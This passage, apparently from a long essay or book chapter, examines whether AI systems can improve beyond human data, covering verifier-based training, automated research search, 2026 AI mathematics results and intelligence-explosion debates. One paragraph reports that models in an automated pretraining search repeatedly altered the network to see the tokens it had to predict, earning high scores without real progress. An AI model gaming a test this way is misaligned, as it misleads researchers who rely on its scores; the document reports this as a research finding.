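An answer key is enough to expose an algebra mistake. STaR, a method Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, used one to train a language model to reason. According to Liu and van der Schaar, the method started with a small set of questions with worked solutions and a larger set with only the final answers. The model attempted the larger set, and the researchers trained it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The model could also see the correct answer as a hint and write reasoning that led to it. The improved model then attempted the questions again.

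People supplied the pretraining text, the worked solutions, the questions and the answers, while the model produced most of the reasoning. For many questions, people don't need to supply the answers, because a computer can work out the sum, run the program or check the proof. The method's weakness is that it checks only the final answer, so bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number also passes.

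STaR trains a model only on its successes, whereas reinforcement learning can also use its failures. Yang says that the reasoning models o1, from OpenAI, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were trained by reinforcement learning on millions of samples. In one common version, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the training procedure compares each answer's score with the group's average. If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25. The right answers are then 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones 0.25 below, so training makes the reasoning in the right answers more likely and the reasoning in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

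### How much a pass or a fail teaches

The only thing that comes from outside in this kind of training is the verdict. If a model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail verdict provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is greatest when half of all attempts succeed, and it falls to almost nothing on very hard tasks:

| Chance of success | Bits per attempt | Average attempts until the first success | Chance that all eight answers in a group fail |
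|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 100 | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 1,000,000 | 99.999% |

If a model has a one in a hundred chance of succeeding at a task, a success provides 6.6 bits of information because it is so surprising, but a failure provides only about 0.014. Most attempts fail, so the model learns little from them except that the task is hard.

Human text provides far more information than verdicts do. If each token of a worked solution is as hard for a model to predict as a coin flip, a 1,000-token solution provides 1,000 bits, at least as much as 1,000 verdicts. Turing wanted his child machine to receive instructions in language for the same reason. A language model that had never been trained on human text would produce random characters and almost never a correct proof. So even when people provide none of the reasoning during reinforcement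 learning, earlier training on their text has usually made the model succeed often enough for verdicts to be informative.

Very hard tasks may still be within reach. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model has an even chance of getting each one right. If a verifier checks only the final result, the model will succeed about once in a million attempts. If the verifier checks every step and the model can retry a failed step, it needs an average of two tries per step, or 40 in all. A verifier can also give more detail than a pass or a fail, such as a program's running time in milliseconds rather than a verdict that it was too slow.

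Another way to keep verdicts informative is to choose tasks of the right difficulty. Self-play in Go does this automatically, because an equal opponent keeps the odds near even. STaR trained on problems near the edge of the model's ability. Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent built on a language model, chose its own tasks. It kept track of what it could do, looked for something new that it could probably learn, and saved each new skill as a short, reusable program. Liu and van der Schaar note that it did better than agents following an expert-designed curriculum. But both approaches need a series of tasks leading from easy to hard. More attempts won't help much if every available problem is either trivial or far too hard.

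### New ability or easier access to old ability

A model has to succeed occasionally before it can learn from success, so it is unclear whether training with a verifier gives it new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Yang takes the second view, that pretraining sets the ceiling and later training can only bring out abilities the model already has.

The main evidence comes from s1-32B, which Yang and colleagues made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on the AIME, a mathematics exam, and from 49.0% to 59.6% on a set of graduate-level science questions. About half of the answers in the training set were wrong. A model can hardly learn mathematics from so few questions with so many wrong answers, so it probably learned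 to make better use of mathematics it already had.

That inference is reasonable for these 1,000 examples, but it is less well supported for longer training. DeepSeek trained a model of the same size on 800,000 examples of reasoning from R1, and it scored 72.6% on the same contest. The further gain of about 23 points could come from more hidden ability that the model already had, or from something the longer training added. Both models also learned by imitating a stronger model's examples, so their results don't show what a model can discover from verdicts alone.

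Researchers often use a measure called pass@k to distinguish the two possibilities. It is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which for independent attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A hypothetical base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set. After reinforcement learning, it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 50%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model would solve more than 99% of them, while the trained model would still solve only half. Training has made the model far more reliable, but it can no longer find some solutions that the base model could. A result like this would support Yang's view.

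Results for very large values of k are hard to interpret, however. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 63% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,000 attempts, despite having no mathematical ability. A proof is much harder to reach by luck, but a language model normally gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text, so with enough attempts it would eventually write any proof. If training raises the chance of a correct proof from one in a trillion to one in two, it makes little sense to say that the model could already write the proof before training.

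Yang reports a result that resembles the narrowing in the example. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to propose ideas for AI research, rewarding it for how well each idea worked in an experiment. The average idea improved, but the best one did not. A better average is enough for routine work, but self-improvement depends most on discovery, where one excellent idea is worth more than many decent ones.

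The claim that trial and error only brings out existing ability is false as a general rule, though. AlphaGo Zero started from random settings and became far stronger than any human player, so its skill can't have been there at the start. In every game it had an opponent of its own strength and a search that graded its moves, both of which are hard to provide for open-ended research. The dispute is therefore about how closely language model training can match those conditions, and a single comparison at one value of k won't settle that.

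### Searching for better training methods

Yang's third method uses the language model to look for better ways to train other models, without changing its own settings. The model describes an idea in plain language and writes the code for it, and an automated system runs the code and returns the measured result. In the first round, all the ideas are new. In later rounds, the model combines the ideas that worked best and proposes some unlike any it has tried. The experimental results give the model information that it could not have obtained by judging its own ideas.

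Yang tested this on two tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all released in the second half of 2025. The results varied widely, even though both tasks had exact scores.

One task was to improve a small model's reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The method Yang supplied reached 48.0% accuracy. Within its first 150 ideas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 69.4% by removing some of the standard method's safeguards and carefully tuning its settings. The best student in a Stanford graduate course had reached 68.8% under the same time limit. The 0.6-point lead means little. The whole search covered about 500 ideas and chose the winner by its score on the same problems, so some of the lead may be luck.

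The other task was to pretrain a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible. Yang's starting code took 35.9 minutes, and the best program the search found with Claude Opus 4.5 took 19.7. Human experts competing on this problem had reached 2.1 minutes by December 2025. The search's best program was therefore nearly twice as fast as the starting code, but it took more than nine times as long as the best human solution.

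Feedback from the experiments helped. On the pretraining task, three rounds of 80 ideas from GPT-5 produced a better result than 240 ideas proposed independently. But only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving as the search continued, while the other two models soon levelled off. They probably either couldn't think of the right ideas or couldn't turn them into working code. They are unlikely to have run out of information to find, since the human record shows how much room for improvement remained.

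The experiments also showed that an outside test is only useful for self-improvement if the system can't get a high score by breaking it. While the researchers were developing the pretraining task, models repeatedly changed the network in ways that let it see the tokens it was supposed to predict, which produced excellent scores without real progress. The researchers had to notice the problem, fix the evaluation settings, and make the network predict one token at a time.

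In the thesis's conclusion, Yang says that all three methods satisfy the definition of self-improvement only by brute force, because "AI compensates for inferior quality with superior quantity". For example, EntiGraph wrote 350 tokens for every token in the original books, and the search tried up to 800 ideas on a single task. Even saying that the methods satisfy the definition seems generous, because GPT-4 wrote the main EntiGraph data, the pretraining method ran for one round, and the models that searched for better training methods did not themselves improve. On the pretraining task, people were also still much better than the AI at improving AI.

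Yang nevertheless hopes that an AI will one day surpass its creators in quality, and offers Einstein's equations as a suggestive analogy, not a proof. In 1917, Einstein found that his theory of gravity did not allow a universe that contained matter and stayed the same size, so he added a term to the equations to allow one. In 1929, Edwin Hubble published evidence that the universe is expanding, as the original equations had implied. The example illustrates that existing knowledge can have consequences far beyond what the people who produced it believe. EntiGraph and AlphaGo Zero also made their gains by drawing out such consequences. But nobody could tell from the equations alone whether they described the real universe, so astronomers had to measure the light of distant galaxies.

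## What current systems have learned beyond their human data

In an experiment like Yang's, the researcher knows what the model trained on. The companies that build the largest systems usually keep their training data secret and choose which results to announce. Judging a claim that such a system has discovered something therefore requires knowing who checked it and whether a person had already found the same thing.

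### The supply of human text

For years, developers improved language models partly by giving them more human text. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues compared the growth of training sets with the stock of public human-written text. They forecast that, if trends continued, developers would be training models on roughly the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. This would happen slightly earlier if developers overtrained their models, which means training small models on unusually large amounts of text to make them capable but cheap to run.

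Because training sets grow exponentially, a larger stock of text makes little difference to when it runs out. If training sets double every year, a stock eight times the size of today's largest set lasts three years, and a stock twice as large as that lasts only four.

Paying people to write more would add little to the volume of training data. Ten thousand specialists who each wrote 2,000 words a day, 250 days a year, would produce five billion words annually. At that rate, they would need more than two thousand years to match the roughly 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3. They would probably contribute more by writing problems and tests, since a model can attempt a problem thousands of times and a good test can mark every attempt.

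Villalobos and colleagues argued that progress might continue through synthetic data, skills that carry over from fields where data are plentiful, and methods that learn more from the same text. The period they forecast has now begun, so the discoveries that companies reported in 2026 are an early test of whether systems can go beyond what people have written. Many of these discoveries are in mathematics, where it is fairly easy to tell whether anyone has already proved a result.

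### Finding an old solution and finding a new one

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing these problems, replied that "open" on his site only meant that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. This was useful, but it added nothing to human knowledge.

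In May 2026, OpenAI published an unreleased model's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, according to the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A large square grid has nearly 2n such pairs, and Erdős thought no arrangement could make the number grow much faster than n. Quanta Magazine reports that the disproof used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days.

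As far as anyone knows, the training data did not contain this disproof, though it presumably contained the mathematics the disproof used. The model combined things that people knew separately. The combination was new and mathematicians learned from it, although a defender of the five-step argument could correctly say that the model was still working on human information.

On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more results from a model called Astra, with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. However, OpenAI had selected these ten. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI did not say how many. Without that number, we can't tell whether Astra solves half the problems it tries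 or one in a thousand.

### Sixty-eight unsolved problems

A month later, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, published a test in which every failure counts. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 problems that Bloom chose from the 652 still open on his site. He looked for problems that seemed hard and interesting, and whose solution would merit a paper in a leading journal if a person found it.

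Each model made one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, but no internet access. It had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean. A program called Comparator then checked that the submission proved exactly the statement Epoch had set and used only permitted axioms.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, at a cost of $218 and $247, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Four other models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. The five models could not have memorised a solution, because nobody knew one in August 2026 and the models' published training cutoffs were in June or earlier.

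Epoch also let Astra try again with larger budgets and different set-ups, and it eventually solved five problems:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of numbers adds up to a different total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra disproved this. The question needs no information from outside mathematics. A reader can check the second set by adding up its fifteen selections.

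The individual successes were cheap, but Epoch spent more than $220,000 on all the attempts, or over $44,000 per problem solved. Another 172 attempts on the remaining problems failed, though the model may still be able to solve some of them. If every attempt had a 1% chance of success, all 172 would fail about 18% of the time. An attempt can also fail even when the model has the right mathematical idea, because a proof can be much longer in Lean. The unit-distance disproof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but a Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because it had to derive a deep result that the Lean library did not yet contain.

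Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that the number of solved problems had risen to 17 by 29 October, many of them through a large release of proofs by OpenAI. That is a quarter of the set, none of which had a known solution in August. The total is not directly comparable with Astra's two, because it includes solutions by anyone, with any budget. Still, such rapid progress on problems that specialists had left unsolved is hard to explain if AI systems stop improving once they know what people know.

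### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each group answers one problem, about 9% of the problems led to a published result.

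OpenAI reports in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If the model spent as long on each failure, the total comes to about 32 hours for each group of results. That is still short compared with the years specialists often spend on such problems.

*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, lists, for example, a manuscript claiming that five colours are not enough to colour a flat surface so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Seven colours were already known to be enough, so if the claim is right, the minimum is six or seven.

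Another manuscript claims a faster way to multiply large matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying matrices is most of the work of running a neural network, so a faster method could help AI systems improve themselves. Doubling the height and width of the tables multiplies the work by eight with the schoolbook method, but would multiply it by only about 4.8 with the new one once the tables are large enough. The record-setting methods of recent decades save time only on tables far larger than any that AI systems use. This one may be no different, so a system can go beyond human knowledge without learning anything that helps build its successor.

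About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). People have to check the rest by reading them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of their release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some only to clarify their assumptions.

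Lean, a verifier, would have rejected a proof with that gap, while a human reader may easily miss a wrong sign on the sixtieth page. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and thought seven relevant. Only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

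Checking the rest may take a long time. One manuscript claims to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result had removed technical difficulties from his own work, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a late-November Financial Times article. But nobody had verified the proof, and Kim did not know whether anyone understood it.

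### Proofs that experts would have rejected

The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no fast method can improve even slightly on the approximate answers that current methods give. The proof has a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently so far understood almost none of the proofs in the release. His wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She told him the manuscript felt like the work of someone on psychedelics.

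Other experts had similar reactions. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. When the article's author asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the high-profile results, its output described at least one of them as "a serious hallucination".

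Some of these harsh judgments may be right. But if OpenAI had trained a model on such readers' marks alone, the model would have learned to avoid proofs that look strange, including correct ones. This is the ceiling that Silver and Sutton warned of. A proof checker accepts any valid proof, however unfamiliar, so a system trained on its results can move away from the way people do mathematics.

People may also have contributed less to the release than it appears. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself. These questions were very specific or contradicted what experts believed, and the mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI did not reply to Scientific American's question about this, and it has not published its prompts. If the mathematicians are right, the model was choosing some of its own problems, as Voyager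 did in Minecraft.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A smooth formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate at a million can't be wrong by more than about 550, and the maximum error grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number.

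Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. A day later, the Mathlib Initiative, which uses Lean to formalise mathematics, and the organisation that develops Lean announced that volunteers had verified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the volunteers used several independent proof checkers. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument.

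People have worked through the proof more slowly. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo is writing an account of the ideas behind it, with help from three AI systems. His second draft was 265 pages long and still lacked some steps, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Before awarding its million-dollar prize for a solution, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

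It is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to Claude. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge wrote in his announcement that he had steered the research towards a promising approach and that Claude made rapid progress near the end. The number theorist Ana Caraiani called the proof in large part a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people built. Both points suggest that Claude didn't do this alone, but they don't explain how the proof could exist if a system can't get past what people already know, since nobody had been able to complete it with those same structures in 167 years. Finding the proof, like factoring a large number, took computation but no new facts about the world.

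Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and other researchers at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof to about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein checked this version with several software tools, which found no errors. Shortening a proof may matter nearly as much for self-improvement as finding it, because a proof less than a hundredth as long should be easier for a person or a later model to learn from. AlphaGo Zero similarly depended on turning long searches into quick guesses.

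### A correct proof of something else

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement. A mathematician still has to confirm that this statement expresses the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Two of OpenAI's most ambitious claims had problems at this stage.

In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It published a paper and a Lean proof, but a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later found that the two did not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution and the paper describes something different. OpenAI says its models may have produced two separate proofs.

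A Lean check also can't show where an idea came from. Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem themselves. They alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies. If they were right, the result would still be correct, but it would be weaker evidence that a system can go beyond its human sources, since the system would have drawn on unpublished human work on the same problem.

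The other claim concerned Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory has a rigorous mathematical foundation. A committee of physicists kept the 1,147-page argument private while examining it, but later released the Lean code and then the argument.

The mathematical physicist Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the model proved only a weak form of existence, which the prize problem's official description explicitly excludes unless the solver also establishes further properties. In a later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he writes that the outside assessments mainly confirm that the Lean code matches the claims in ordinary language. Woit is a severe critic who accuses OpenAI of fraud over related particle physics claims, but anyone can check his objection about weak existence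 by comparing the formal statement with the published problem.

Epoch avoids this difficulty by fixing each formal statement before a model starts work, which is possible when someone already knows what question to ask. A system that chooses its own questions needs another way to judge whether a result is worth having, because a proof checker tests whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem is important.

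### Why the confirmed discoveries are in mathematics

All of these discoveries are in a field where results can be checked easily and unusually reliably, and checking is getting easier. OpenAI says that its models wrote Lean versions of two of their October proofs within a day of finding them in ordinary language, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026). One is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which sets a limit on how quickly any program can solve certain logic puzzles. Three leading specialists are in charge of the outside review.

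One explanation for this pattern is that systems can get beyond human knowledge only where their attempts can be checked. They can attempt proofs millions of times and reliably find out whether each one is correct, which they can't do with, say, economic policy. If this is right, we can't infer much from better proofs about what the same systems will discover in fields without such a test.

But the pattern could also come from how people recognise discoveries. If a system produced a hundred correct new ideas in mathematics and a hundred in economics, mathematicians could use Lean to confirm many of the mathematical ones within weeks. Economists could confirm an idea about the long-term effects of a tax only after some government adopted the tax and ten years passed. An observer at the end of 2026 would see discoveries only in mathematics, even though the system was equally good at both.

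An easy way to check answers is not enough by itself. Astra had the same proof checker for all 68 of Epoch's problems and solved five. Yang's search for faster ways to train a language model also had an exact score, and it still fell far short of human experts. That result is more relevant to self-improvement than any theorem, because the task was to improve AI. However, the search used models from 2025, and a year has made a large difference to what models can do in mathematics.

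Much depends on whether the skills a system learns in mathematics carry over to other subjects, a possibility that Villalobos and colleagues raised. Researchers could test this even in fields that have no automatic checker like Lean. They could ask a system and a group of specialists to predict, say, which of 200 new alloys will be strongest, and keep both sets of predictions sealed until the alloys are tested. If the system beats specialists at proofs but not at alloys, its advantage probably depends on practice with a verifier. If it beats them at both, the lack of confirmed discoveries in other fields may have more to do with how long testing takes.

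## How fast the physical world yields information

A prediction about 200 new alloys is of little use until someone has cast the alloys and pulled them apart. Understanding AI's late-2023 essay *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* first claims that AI will have nothing left to learn, then makes the milder claim that this kind of testing will slow it down. To support the first claim, it describes a physics student who reaches the frontier of her subject after 20 textbooks and would gain little from another 180, because they mostly repeat what she already knows. AI systems might similarly level off near human performance on many tasks once they know what people know.

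When the student reaches the frontier of human knowledge, she goes to graduate school and tries to make discoveries, which is much slower than reading about Newton's. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials while looking for a good light bulb filament, and the essay expects new machines, new products and military plans to need similar trial and error. Trial and error slows progress at the frontier but doesn't end it, since graduate students do eventually discover things.

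### Science without a teacher

Hall thought the history of science was the most compelling argument that a learner can improve without limit. A single scientist stores memories slowly, grows old and dies, but the scientific community replaces its members and keeps their results. At any time its members share assumptions that limit what they can see, but over the centuries the community has replaced those too, as when people gave up the idea that the ground stands still. Hall saw no upper bound on what science could learn in the long run. He added that anyone who can build a machine as intelligent as a person can build one that emulates the scientific community.

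Yudkowsky makes a related point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked. He writes that human civilisation taught itself because there were no aliens to learn from. If a learner could never surpass its teachers, people would still know only what the first people knew.

Hall's argument works only if "human level" means the level of a research scientist. He suspected that the average person falls just short of what open-ended learning requires. He thought a fast machine with an IQ of 100 might just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 might improve itself.

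An emulated community could also work together better than a real one. Every new physicist must learn physics from the beginning, whereas copying software also copies its knowledge. People also combine their efforts badly. Yudkowsky mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum, guided by four chess masters.

However, chess requires no laboratory experiments. A program that emulated the scientific community could reproduce its discussions but would lack its telescopes, greenhouses and accelerators. If the program thought a thousand times as fast as people do, growing a bacterial culture for twelve hours would seem to it to take more than a year. Hall's argument is a strong reply to the claim that learning stops at human level, but it doesn't establish how long further learning would take.

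### Growing effort and steady progress

Science may not be speeding up. François Chollet, who created the neural network software Keras, used science as a counterexample to an intelligence explosion in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, because science improves its own tools and methods as a self-improving AI would. He thought physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics was moving no faster than in 1920, even though the number of researchers kept growing.

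Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet about recent history but blames the way people organise research. He says that bureaucracies obstruct their own work and that no human brain can hold everything a field has learned. He wouldn't expect a single machine to have these problems. Chollet also makes the wider claim that self-improving systems don't grow exponentially in practice, and Yudkowsky replies that the world economy does.

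Neither of them has a good measure of scientific progress. The economy also grows because there are more people and more machines, so we can't use its growth to measure how fast knowledge is growing. Chollet's comparison of two half-centuries of physics is an impression, though many physicists might share it.

In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) had already tried to explain the pattern with a simulation. A field contains 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact and takes a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 units of effort each, and choose the remaining discoveries that give them the most impact. On average, the first researcher achieved an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that discovery gets exponentially harder, so an exponentially growing workforce can only keep progress steady.

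His figures don't support that conclusion. If impact fell exponentially from 801 to 310, the third researcher would achieve about 120, not 246. The figures are much closer to a square-root law, in which four times as many researchers achieve twice as much in total. That law also follows from Chollet's assumptions as long as easy, important discoveries remain. If the workforce doubles every twenty years, the law implies that total impact doubles every forty, which is slower but still exponential growth.

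Chollet's model of a self-improving AI has a different problem. Each discovery is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. If the fraction is a half, the discoveries are worth

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …

and the total never exceeds 2. The AI stalls because Chollet assumed that only a finite amount of progress is available. He says as much, remarking that the result is intuitive if there is only so much to discover about intelligence. Nothing in the model puts the total near human level.

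Suppose Chollet is nevertheless right that steady progress takes exponentially more effort. By his estimate, the number of scientists grew about tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century. Suppose also that the last fifty years of progress took a million scientists, and that each further step of the same size takes ten times as much work as the one before. Machines that do the work of a billion scientists would then finish the next step in six months, the second in another five years, and the third in another fifty.

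In this example, a century of progress takes five and a half years, and then the old pace returns. So even if Chollet's premise holds, rising difficulty doesn't rule out a sudden and very large advance beyond what people know. But the example assumes that research consists entirely of thinking.

### What thinking can't speed up

In 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg asked a mailing list what would most limit the speed at which intelligence can amplify itself. He had just attended a workshop where some people were confident that the process would be fast and others that it would be slow. Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay written with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, reproduces the seven candidates he offered:

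1. economic growth
2. the availability of investment
3. gathering empirical information, by experiment or by interacting with an environment
4. the complexity of software
5. the demand for hardware compared with the supply
6. bandwidth
7. delays caused by the speed of light

Only the third is about information, and Sandberg listed it as something that might make self-improvement slow, not something that would end it.

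The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks the third is decisive. In *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, he uses that word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He imagines a superhuman AI appearing in 2045 and says that not much would happen the next day. It couldn't learn how cells age by reading everything biologists have written, because the necessary experiments haven't been done. Those experiments take days, months or years, and greater intelligence can't speed up a cell's metabolism. A simulated cell could run faster, but someone would still have to check it against real cells, which would take as long as any other experiment on them.

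Kelly accepts that AI could speed up science considerably, but argues that discovery won't be instant. That argument doesn't justify telling readers not to worry about an intelligence explosion in their lifetimes, because a process far too slow to happen in a day can still finish within ten years.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, imagines millions of copies of an AI, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He names five things that would hold them back: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics. He expects the AIs to make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years, but is very sceptical that they could make 100 years of progress in one year.

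This difference exists because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Suppose a treatment needs ten rounds of mouse experiments, each designed from the results of the last, and each round takes six months. The work takes at least five years, however clever the researchers are. They could develop a hundred treatments at the same time, but none would be ready sooner.

If a share w of a project's time is waiting that can't be shortened, and thinking makes up the rest and becomes s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

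1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

With thinking a thousand times as fast, small differences in w matter a great deal:

| Share of time spent waiting | How much faster the project goes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 20% | 5 times |
| 2% | 48 times |
| 0.1% | 500 times |

Yudkowsky once guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times as fast but had to use ordinary computers, AI would progress perhaps 50 times as fast. By the formula, just under 2% of the original time would then be unavoidable waiting (w). He also expected the researchers to switch to smaller experiments that finish sooner, so w depends partly on which experiments people choose.

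### Few observations or slow ones

Yudkowsky accepts that any learner needs some experience, but he points out that this doesn't make the amount large. His example is a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. A simple rule for learning from experience estimates the chance of heads, after M heads and N tails, as

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 200 flips with 146 heads, the estimate is 147/202, or 72.8%. A learner that started out knowing nothing about this coin now knows almost as much about it as an expert does.

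Two hundred coin flips take a few minutes. Recording whether 200 patients are alive five years after an operation gives the same amount of information, but it takes five years if all the patients are treated at once, and a thousand years if each operation waits for the previous patient's result. The time therefore depends on how many observations the learner needs, how long each one takes, and how many can happen at once.

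An experimenter can often save time by using more material. The engineer who needs to know a rope's breaking load to within a kilogram can find it with ten well-chosen tests, which take ten days if each rope must hang for a day. If she instead hangs 31 evenly spaced loads on the first day, each from its own rope, she narrows the range to 32 kilograms, and she can find the answer with 31 more ropes on the second day. With 1,023 ropes she could finish in one day. She learns less from each extra rope on average, but she gets the answer sooner. More rope can't shorten the test itself, so to finish in under a day she would have to invent a quicker one.

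Intelligence can be used to invent quicker tests and to find designs that need less testing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the second to the Understanding AI essayist, who had asked him about trial and error. A very intelligent designer could choose structures that, like toy bricks that click into place, work over a wide range of values of some unknown quantity instead of requiring one exact value. This can save a lot of testing, but the designer has to know how wide the range of possible values is.

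### Are experiments already as fast as they can be?

Loosemore and Goertzel argue that experiments are unlikely to be anywhere near their speed limit. Companies complain that good researchers are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow. If the world had twice as many scientists, some of them would surely find faster ways to run experiments. Otherwise science would have run out of available talent just as experiments reached their maximum speed, which would be a strange coincidence.

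They admit that some experiments may resist speeding up, just as nine women can't produce a baby in one month, but it is hard to tell in advance which ones. In research on how chips are made, for example, a clever experimenter might use a much smaller and quicker test to get information that seemed to require waiting for a silicon crystal to grow.

The history of genetics suggests that better methods and ideas can speed up what people learn from the physical world. Amodei notes that the cost of reading a genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude in a couple of decades because people invented better methods. He also cites CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that people now use to edit genes. Biologists had known of it since the 1980s, but about 25 years passed before anyone realized they could use it this way. They spent some of that time on experiments to find out what CRISPR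 does in bacteria, but some of the delay was probably because nobody had thought of using it to edit genes.

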